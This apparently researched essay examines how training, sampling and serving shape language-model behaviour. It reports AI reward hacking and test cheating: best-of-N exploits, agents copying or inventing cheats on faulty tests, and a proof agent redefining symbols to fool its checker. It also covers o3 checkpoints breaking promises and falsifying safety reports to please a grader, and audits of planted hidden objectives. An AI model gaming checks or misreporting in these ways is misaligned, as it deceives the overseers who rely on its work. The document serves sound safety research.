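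*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) sampled each model at least 30 times per question and divided its error into bias, which is the same from sample to sample, and variance, which isn't. Variance generally made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned. If long reasoning uncovered a settled preference, answers to the same question should instead agree more as the reasoning gets longer. On a set of hard science questions, even among answers to a single question, the longer ones were less consistent than the shorter ones but about as accurate. On open-ended safety questions, answers also varied more where the reasoning was longer, and Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample.

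This favours composition, at least for Sonnet 4, but not conclusively. In most of these comparisons the models determined how long they reasoned, so a model's uncertainty could have produced both long reasoning and varied answers. When Hägele and colleagues set larger reasoning budgets, the share of variance fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A 13-point shift across 953 questions is also systematic, even if the individual answers are erratic.

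*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests the content of reasoning separately from its length, measuring how often models put protecting a subject first even when the consequences favour a different choice. Inserting reasoning that prioritises protection made models more likely to make the protective choice. Raising the models' own effort settings, on 285 prompts with four samples each, had no uniform effect, and in several models the protective choice became less common. The content of the reasoning trace can therefore change a decision, but a larger reasoning budget doesn't reliably add any particular content.

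A more direct test would interrupt Sonnet 4's reasoning at regular intervals and force an answer each time. If the model already had a preference, its forced answers should move towards that preference and stay there, however the prompt was worded. If it was forming a preference as it reasoned, the answers should depend on which themes came up first. Until someone runs this test, it is safest to make claims only about the combination of weights, prompt and reasoning budget. Companies can also change the budget after release, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reasoning setting, so a rate measured at one budget may not describe the product for long.

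### Selecting answers with an imperfect scorer

The computation added in best-of-N has its own objective, the scorer's. Engineers use selection because it usually helps at first, which the earlier example of a scorer that always scores a trick highest did not show.

Suppose a model gives a good answer 30 per cent of the time and a poor one 69 per cent of the time. The remaining 1 per cent are exploits, worthless answers that the scorer rates highly. The scorer gives poor answers 0.2, good ones 0.8 and exploits 1.0. Best-of-N returns an exploit if any of the N drafts is one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. It returns a poor answer only if every draft is poor, which has probability 0.69^N.

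| N | Good | Poor | Exploit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 73% | 23% | 4% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% | 0.89 |
| 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 0.98 |

The share of good answers peaks at N = 10 and then collapses, while the average score keeps rising. An engineer who monitored only the score would keep raising N. To users, the final system would seem determined to fool its grader, yet the model still produces the exploit only once in a hundred drafts, the same rate as before. Its weights need not link the exploit to a high score, because the scorer assigns that score.

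Best-of-N sampling can only select an exploit that the model's existing weights can generate. If each draft has probability p of being an exploit, the chance that at least one of N drafts is an exploit is at most N times p. A one-in-a-million exploit therefore appears in at most 16 in a million answers under best-of-16. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each rewarded exploit can make the next one more likely.

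Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave an early account of the problem in 2023. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) summarises the finding that optimising too hard against an imperfect scorer, in training or at run time, can eventually lower the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall as N increases. It assumes that the scorer goes wrong on answers unlike those it learned from, and its remedy, called caution, is to score those answers pessimistically. With this change, results kept improving at larger N. The drawback is that caution may also penalise unusual answers that are exceptionally good. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-N that rules out exploitation of the scorer in theory, but notes that it may be too conservative in practice.

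In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a gentler rule called soft best-of-N, which picks a draft at random with odds that grow exponentially with its score. In the example above, suppose the odds are proportional to exp(7 × score). With unlimited drafts, the system would return good answers 85 per cent of the time and exploits 12 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-N would return only exploits.

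Reinforcement learning with the same scorer and a penalty β of 1/7 would also have an exploit rate of 12 per cent at its optimum, since the optimum again multiplies each answer's probability by exp(7 × score). Users couldn't tell the two systems apart, but an engineer could by switching off the selection. The exploit rate would drop to 1 per cent in the system that selects answers at run time and stay at 12 per cent in the one trained by reinforcement learning.

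A safety filter doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the filter makes mistakes too. If 10 per cent of drafts are unsafe and the filter misses 2 per cent of those, one draft in 500 is unsafe and gets through. If the scorer ranks such drafts highest, best-of-100 sampling returns an unsafe draft 18 per cent of the time.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use a formula that gives the model and the scorer separate controls:

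π(y) ∝ p(y)^α × exp(b × r(y))

Here p(y) is the model's probability for an answer and r(y) is its score. (They write β for b.) Raising α sharpens the model's distribution, as in the power distribution, and raising b gives the scorer more influence. They tested the formula on multiple-choice science questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that can read images, and a scorer they made wrong at a chosen rate. The model alone was right 63.4 per cent of the time. A system that followed only the scorer was exactly as accurate as the scorer, so a bad scorer could make it very inaccurate.

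Wang and his co-authors then fitted α and b on 200 questions with known answers. The combination generally did better than the model or the scorer alone. When the scorer was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the best b was negative, so a high score counted against an answer. A model with the same weights can thus appear to favour high-scoring answers or avoid them, depending on the sign of b, which is set outside the network. Fitting b requires some questions with known answers, which engineers often lack for the behaviour they most want to control.

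### Feedback from earlier rounds

An engineer writes the selection rule in best-of-N, but something similar can arise from ordinary use of a deployed agent, because the agent sees what its earlier actions led to. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls one result in-context reward hacking. Over repeated rounds of feedback, with no change to its weights, the system does better on a stand-in for what its operators want, such as engagement with its posts, while harmful side effects grow.

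Pan had GPT-4 run a Twitter account and refine its tweets over several rounds. The tweets became more engaging and also more toxic, and two toxicity classifiers gave similar results. Instructing the model to avoid toxic tweets did not prevent the rise in toxicity. Engagement and toxicity also increased when four GPT-4 accounts competed with each other.

A loop like this can push text in one direction even when the rewriting itself favours none. If a program rewrites a tweet ten times, making it one notch sharper or one notch milder at random each time, the average result is no sharper than the original. If the program also discards any rewrite that gets less engagement, and sharper tweets always get more, the tweet is five notches sharper on average after ten rounds. The rewrites are still random, so the direction comes entirely from the engagement count and the rule for discarding.

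A language model contributes more to the loop than that program does. Its weights must at least enable it to write the toxic tweet and to use feedback in its context. They may also contain the knowledge that insults attract attention, in which case the model can go directly to toxic tweets. That may be why the effect was worse in the larger models of the Claude 3 family, though larger models differ in other ways too. Training can increase the weights' contribution. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a score displayed in its context.

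In a second set of experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used simulated software tools that sometimes returned errors. Both models used the error messages to recover, but the more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. Raising the error rate also made GPT-3.5 violate more of its constraints. A test in which every tool worked the first time would not have shown these effects. Pan therefore recommends running tests for more rounds of feedback, simulating more kinds of feedback loop, and injecting unusual observations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 are old models, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often current systems would behave this way.

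### A cheat that spreads between agents

Agents can also receive feedback about one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on released models with fixed weights. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Its instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required it to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

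When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The accepted cheat might act as permission or simply provide a method that works. Vaid varied these separately, and the table compares results from three of the experiments with gpt-5.6-luna. "Acceptance mentioned" means the agent read that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In the bottom-right cell, the cheat was also labelled as accepted.

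| | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance not mentioned | 6% (4 of 68) | 64% (54 of 84) |
| Acceptance mentioned | 44% (30 of 68) | 96% (81 of 84) |

Either ingredient alone raised cheating a great deal, so neither explanation is enough. The comparison is rough because some agents worked alone and others in teams. The 44 per cent is especially striking because those agents had no cheat to copy and invented one from a single sentence about how the checker worked.

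When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted.

The behaviour depended heavily on what remained in an agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then worked on a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39 per cent compared with 32 per cent. A habit stored in the weights would have carried over to the fresh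 agent in full.

The weights still matter, because the same record affected models very differently. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in the record it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The record can supply a method and a sign of approval, but the weights must already dispose the model to put these ahead of an explicit rule. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't identify what made Opus 5.5 resistant. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

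Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a cheat for itself. The agents were writing mathematical proofs for an automatic checker, and one discovered that redefining the symbols in a theorem could turn an unproven conjecture into a trivial statement without changing its text. It saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. Clearing the first agent's context would not have stopped the spread, because the proofs were still in the library.

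## Experiments that change the training and keep the sampler

In Vaid's experiments, the rate of cheating changed while the weights stayed fixed. The reverse design fixes the sampler and changes the weights. Unrelated models differ in too many ways for a useful comparison, so the best comparisons use checkpoints, copies of the weights that a developer saves at intervals during one training run.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

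In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model had learned to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. They call this behaviour reward-seeking.

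Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that shares the developers' aims, because both give the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what o3 believed about the grader by training it further on thousands of fake documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, written by a language model. One set of documents states that OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks to Python programs that build lists with a comprehension, a compact one-line form, than to those that use a loop. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so o3 can't simply copy the behaviour.

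Putting the claim in the prompt would be easier, but the model might not treat it as true, or might respond as if it were being tested. When a prompt described a conflict between a grader's wishes and a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the user's style.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work either. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one known authority. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that EU law requires comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour followed the documents but didn't show whom it was trying to please.

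The final method puts two authorities in conflict and trains two copies of the same checkpoint on opposite stories. The table lists the behaviour expected under each motive.

| Motive | Copy A: grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy B: grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the grader | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Pleasing users | Loops | Comprehensions |
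| Habit | Usual mix | Usual mix |

The score is the log-odds of a comprehension in copy A minus the log-odds in copy B. Habit contributes equally to both, so it cancels out. A positive score means the grader's wishes had more influence than the users'.

Højmark and colleagues used three matters of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of style matter, pair of authorities (six) and direction (two). On average across 14 coding tests, scores for pairs that included the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, while scores for other pairs stayed flat or changed much less.

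Another test involved honesty. The model could finish a programming task only by using a certain file-editing tool, but to get the rights it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

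| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke promises at a rate close to the 87 per cent before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety reports, gave a similar pattern.

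The method passed most of its checks. It identified the right authority for each of the three specially trained models on short programming tasks, although the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three other tests. It also gave higher scores to models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had led them to cheat on programming tests. In short tasks, the grader's average influence on the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

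vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model may just mean that the recipe doesn't suit it. But their evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, so it's not yet clear how general the effect is.

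A high score also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want approval to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. The contrast between grader and user wouldn't distinguish between motives that would all lead a model to please the grader.

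### What a constant sampler cancels

The main text of the o3 study doesn't state the temperature or truncation setting. Does this matter if the sampler was the same for every checkpoint?

If the promise-breaking rates came from plain sampling and depended on a single token, the rates under other samplers could be calculated from the odds.

| Sampler | Early checkpoint (completion, honesty) | Late checkpoint (completion, honesty) |
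|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40%, 24% | 87%, 9% |
| T = 0.5 | 31%, 9% | 98%, 1% |
| Greedy | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

In log-odds, the early gap is 0.75 and the late gap is 4.2. At temperature 0.5 both double, so the late gap is still 5.6 times the early one. A constant temperature cancels from this ratio but still affects the percentages. Under greedy decoding, the early checkpoint would seem to have no sensitivity to its grader, and a tester would conclude that the sensitivity appeared from nothing during training.

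Truncation affects even the ratio of the late gap to the early one. Top-p with p = 0.9 would leave the early checkpoint unchanged but remove the late checkpoint's 9 per cent option, because the other option has 91 per cent. Højmark and colleagues avoid infinite log-odds by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. With 300 answers, a rate of zero then becomes 1 in 302, and the late gap grows from 4.2 to about 7.6. The late gap would then be ten times the early one instead of 5.6 times, so applying the same truncation rule to every checkpoint would have exaggerated the effect of training. Drawing more answers would make the late gap larger still.

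Keeping the sampler constant also doesn't correct for a change in the weights that acts like a change in temperature. Reinforcement learning often sharpens a model's probabilities, and if it had doubled all of o3's token scores, every gap in log-odds would have doubled without any change in what the model favours. Two results count against this explanation. First, the scores for pairs without the grader barely grew, although this is a useful control only if they weren't close to zero to begin with. Second, sharpening can't push a rate across 50 per cent, so it couldn't have produced the 87 per cent. Doubling the early checkpoint's scores would change 40 and 24 per cent to 31 and 9, and doubling them again would give 16 and 1.

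Other parts of the run-time procedure may change along with the weights. For example, later checkpoints may reason for longer under the same settings, which gives them more chances to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) separates the effects of training on four jobs done by agents that answer questions by searching the web: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing queries, and extracting the final answer. Even a clean comparison of checkpoints treats training as a single change. Here, the trained weights do some of the jobs and the weights from before reinforcement learning do the rest, within the same run. Trying all 16 combinations gives a Shapley value for each job and measures of how the jobs interact.

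Training raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but better search queries never accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gain. In larger models, or models that already formatted answers well, more of the gain came from extracting the answer than from reasoning. A tester who saw only the total gain might have assumed that the agent had learned to search better.

### Why a habit spreads during training

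o3 reasons about its grader, though nobody rewarded it for doing so. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more or less common. The paper tests the framework on a range of models and training pipelines.

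*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level over one training step is

T_after − T_before = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait have a higher ω than outputs without it. The equation holds exactly whenever each output's trait score stays fixed, because it only tracks which outputs gained probability. Researchers still need to look at the rewards and the network to find out why those outputs gained.

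Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 per cent of its attempts at a problem. Those attempts pass 60 per cent of the time, and the others pass 40 per cent of the time. One training step multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by 1.5, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, passing attempts that reason about the grader rise from 0.12 to 0.18, failing ones stay at 0.08, and the total for all attempts is 1.22. After rescaling, the share of attempts that reason about the grader is 0.26/1.22, or 21.3 per cent.

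How common the habit becomes depends on how varied the training is. If the model keeps practising the same problem, it learns which attempts pass, and the habit's share levels off at 27 per cent, its share of the passing attempts. If every step uses new problems, the model can't memorise the answers, and in this example it can learn only that reasoning about the grader helps. Each step then multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.3/1.2, and after 50 steps its share is 93 per cent.

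Real training lies between these two cases, since models also learn skills that carry over to new problems. The example still shows how variety could favour a general habit over narrow tricks. *Physics of RL* finds a similar effect in a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. The o3 results fit this account but don't test it, because the checkpoints differ in training time and nobody varied the diversity of the problems separately.

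A developer can't spot these changes from the reward alone. In one set of simulations, *Trait Hitchhiking* keeps the rewards fixed and varies only which actions carry the trait. The trait develops differently across these simulations even though the reward curve stays the same.

The sampler also affects training, because reinforcement learning updates the model using sampled attempts. If truncation or a low temperature keeps a habit out of those attempts, training cannot reward it. Even when an experiment fixes the sampler at test time, researchers can therefore attribute to training an effect that depended on the sampler used during training.

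### Inferring objectives from checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues had to decide in advance which motive to test. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method, Obj-Disco, that looks for objectives nobody has thought of. It needs the whole sequence of checkpoints and the reward scores, and tries to explain the scores as a simple combination of objectives written in plain language:

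reward(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y))

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. Each r is a score between 0 and 1 for one objective, like conciseness, and C is a simple function that combines the scores, such as a weighted sum.

The method adds one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts where the objectives chosen so far explain the reward worst.
2. It shows a language model how the answers to those prompts changed across the checkpoints, and asks for the main trend.
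3. It keeps the suggestion that best reduces the remaining error.
4. It checks that other models, given only the description, score answers in much the same way, and that the average score follows a smooth trend over training.

Suppose a reward model has a hidden rule that gives two points for brevity and one for agreeing with the user. In the first round, the language model would probably find the reward for brevity, which explains more of the total. The largest remaining errors would then be on prompts where users state an opinion. In the second round, the language model would see mostly those prompts, which would make the reward for agreement much easier to notice.

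In tests with known objectives, Obj-Disco captured more than 90 per cent of the reward's behaviour, and it did about as well on popular open reward models. In a safety case study, it found that the reward also encouraged more permissive discussion of illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. Developers can remove such an incentive once they know about it.

Obj-Disco describes the training objective, which may differ from the learned objective. If a reward-seeker and a model that truly prefers short answers both became briefer in the same way during training, Obj-Disco would return "conciseness" for both. Telling them apart would require something like the contrastive test, which changes what the model believes about the reward.

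The trend check also depends on the sampler. Suppose a single token decides whether the model agrees with the user, and the probability of agreeing goes from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60 over five checkpoints. Plain sampling shows a gradual rise, but greedy decoding shows no agreement in the first three checkpoints and constant agreement in the last two. The method fits smoothly rising curves, such as lines and power laws, so the jump might lead it to reject a real trend. A researcher who saw only the greedy results might also report that a new goal had suddenly emerged.

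### A hidden objective with a known answer

With o3, nobody knows the correct result in advance. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others avoided this problem in 2025 by deliberately giving a model a hidden objective. They trained it to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want this. According to Højmark and colleagues, this training also used synthetic documents about what reward models prefer. The model then exploited five biases it had not practised exploiting, as well as new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. This generalisation is the best reason to call the result an objective, since memorised habits would not have covered the new biases.

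Four teams who didn't know the objective then audited the model. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts and examining its internal states. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not find it. This is what one would expect if many explanations fit the same outputs, but one team's failure is weak evidence, especially since a more skilled or luckier team might have got the model to reveal its objective.

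Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public replica of the model so other researchers can compare auditing methods on a case where they know the answer.

Audits may be better at finding planted objectives than ones that arose by themselves. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal states before and after training on a narrow topic, and found strong biases that simple tools can use to identify the topic. A model that acquired an objective gradually, over millions of varied problems, might have no such obvious trace, so an auditor could miss it.

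### Comparing the order of tokens

A researcher with two sets of weights can also compare their probabilities directly, without sampling any text. One simple test is to check whether both rank the possible next tokens in the same order. Temperature never changes this ranking, so if training has changed it, no temperature setting could have had the same effect.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, applied this to "hyperfitting", which means training a model on a small set of texts until it predicts them almost perfectly. They trained on 2,000 texts for 260 passes. Under greedy decoding, the model's writing becomes more varied, though one might expect it to do little more than repeat the training texts. Its next-token distributions also become much more concentrated, so the training could just have the same effect as lowering the temperature.

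To test this, they lowered the sampling temperature of the original TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, until its next-token distributions were about as concentrated as the hyperfitted version's.

| Measure | Original, T = 1 | Original, T = 0.59 | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Rank correlation with the original | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.430 |
| Same top token as the original | 100% | 99.7% | 57.0% |
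| Repeated word pairs | 59.2% | 60.4% | 14.0% |

(In exact arithmetic the cooled model's rank correlation would also be 1, so the small shortfall is presumably due to rounding.)

Hyperfitting removed most of the repetition, while cooling left it unchanged, even though both models have low entropy. About 13 per cent of the tokens that the hyperfitted model chose had ranked below tenth in the original model. When Li and colleagues instead added the same fixed adjustment to the original model's scores in every context, the repetition got worse. The hyperfitted model's reordering of tokens therefore depends on context and isn't a general preference for rarer words. They found similar reordering in three other small models.

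This settles the question about temperature for these models, but a changed token order doesn't rule out every sampler. In the four-turn K conversation, the power distribution puts K ahead of the repeat, although the underlying model ranks K far behind. Training a model to imitate a whole-text sampler could also change how it ranks tokens without adding any information about the world.

Training can also have an effect without changing the order of the options. In the earlier example of a vague request, training with β = 1 doubled the rate of asking a question from 20 to 40 per cent, but answering immediately was still more likely. Because there were only two options, sampling the original model at a temperature of about 3.6 would have had the same effect. Three or more options allow a stricter test, because temperature scales all the gaps in log-probability by the same factor. If the gaps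 between three tokens go from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3, the order stays the same, but a change in temperature could not have produced the new gaps.

### Scoring fixed answers

Token order describes one step at a time. To compare whole answers, researchers can write two replies in advance and calculate each one's probability under different weights. This can reveal changes in the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in samples, such as a rise from one in a billion to one in a million.

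Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used this method in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* to study emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour seen earlier in models trained on insecure code. They trained three versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They paired each prompt with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The score is the misaligned answer's average log-probability per token minus the aligned answer's.

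Training raised this score on all 50 main prompts in the medical and financial versions and on 49 in the sports version. The scoring used no sampler, so the increase is due to the weights. But Haseeb and Tahir state that the score doesn't directly estimate how often a model will generate misaligned text, and their results show why. They also drew 16 answers to each of nine prompts, at temperature 1 without top-p truncation.

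| Training topic | Average score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

The scores are all close to zero. The sports version scores lower than the medical one but gives more misaligned answers. With nine prompts, that difference could be chance. A more basic reason for the mismatch is that the score compares two particular texts, while the rate of misaligned answers sums over all texts of each kind.

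Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and the score is −0.01. The misaligned text is then 0.14 times as probable as the aligned one (the exponential of −0.01 × 200). If there are 100 equally probable wordings of the misaligned answer and ten of the aligned one, the model still gives a misaligned answer 58 per cent of the time. Relabelling the statements in the K conversation had a similar effect. The choice of texts can also bias the score, and here the medical version had written both answers in every pair.

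A likelihood score is good evidence that training pushed the weights in some direction, but poor evidence of how the model will behave for users. Measuring that behaviour requires samples from the procedure that users will get.

### What internal evidence adds

Haseeb and Tahir also looked for the parts of the network responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which move information from one place in a text to another. For each version, they picked the five heads that contributed most to an internal difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Three of the five were the same in all three versions. As each model wrote, they replaced the output of its five heads at every token with what the original model's heads would have produced. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

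| Training topic | Unchanged | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The sampler, prompts and random seeds stayed the same, and the answers remained as coherent as before. Unlike a comparison of checkpoints, this experiment shows which part of the change in the weights matters for the behaviour. That part doesn't explain all of the behaviour, since between 11 and 23 per cent of the answers were still misaligned. The internal difference traced in the experiment may also partly reflect style or topic, and a head that helps to produce reckless advice need not represent a goal.

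The work of Minder and colleagues suggests similar caution in studying reward-seeking. Both copies of o3 in the contrastive test read about graders, users and coding style, so both could have internal traces of all three subjects. Those traces would show what the model had read about, but researchers would still have to observe its choices to find out which authority it follows.

Evidence from inside a model is more persuasive when researchers change a representation and the behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal states detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, internal signals differed between environments that were easier to cheat and those that were harder,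 and the difference grew over training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

The result for Fable 5 shows that the representation helped the model earn reward, which neither the model's outputs nor the 5 per cent figure could establish. It doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval or used its knowledge of the grader to work out what the task required, because suppressing the representation could lower the reward in either case.

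Even these measurements depend on the sampler, because once a model has begun to write, its internal states depend partly on the words the sampler has picked. If a lower temperature made the model less likely to begin a line of thought about its grader, the monitor would detect less awareness even though the weights were the same. To compare two checkpoints fairly, researchers can give both the same fixed text to read, although it may be text that neither is likely to write.

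## Deployed systems: changes traced to serving, settings and training

When users complain that a chatbot is behaving differently, its engineers can undo a recent change and see whether the problem goes away. Developers have published findings from such counterfactual tests several times. These accounts cover systems with millions of users, but each comes from a company explaining a fault in its own product, and outsiders can check very little of it.

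### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing text that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to a bug in the step that chooses tokens, introduced by a change meant to improve the user experience. Each token is identified by a number, and the faulty step chose slightly wrong numbers. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small numerical error can produce the wrong word, which then becomes part of the context for the next one.

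The cause was in the inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics processors, which gave incorrect results on some hardware configurations. OpenAI's description leaves it unclear whether the error arose in calculating the probabilities or in drawing the token, but neither would change the stored weights.

OpenAI announced an investigation at 11.40 pm, reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and declared ChatGPT normal at 7.14 the next morning. It published the cause about 18 hours after that. OpenAI said that engineers had released a fix and confirmed that it worked, but didn't describe how they found the bug. Engineers can easily recognise a malfunction when a model produces nonsense, but this is harder when the model still writes fluently and is only somewhat worse than before.

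### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. The software developer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that some accused Anthropic of deliberately degrading the model to save money. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) instead attributes the decline to three separate faults.

| Fault | Effect | Models | Dates |
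|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the main fix began |
| Wrong settings on Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest |
| Compiler error in token selection | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) |

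The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, rising to 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing on 29 August. If a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones probably did too, so the fault could affect one user repeatedly and another not at all. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

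Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumes that the long-text servers ran a model with somewhat different training. If so, users sent to those servers by mistake were getting different weights. Anthropic describes only a difference in configuration, and an outsider can't tell which is right.

The compiler error is the clearest case of a fault in the sampler. Claude normally uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so the program first has to find the most probable tokens. The list of tokens is spread over tens of chips, which makes exact sorting slow. Anthropic therefore used an approximate search that was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens. The trouble developed in stages:

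1. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits.
2. TPUs work natively with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed.
3. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed. For example, probabilities of 0.412 and 0.413 are equal after rounding to this 16-bit format but different in 32 bits.
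4. As a result, the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the candidates altogether.
5. In December 2024, engineers noticed tokens going missing at temperature 0 and added a workaround.
6. In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem.
7. The workaround had been hiding a second bug. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the approximate search returned completely wrong results.

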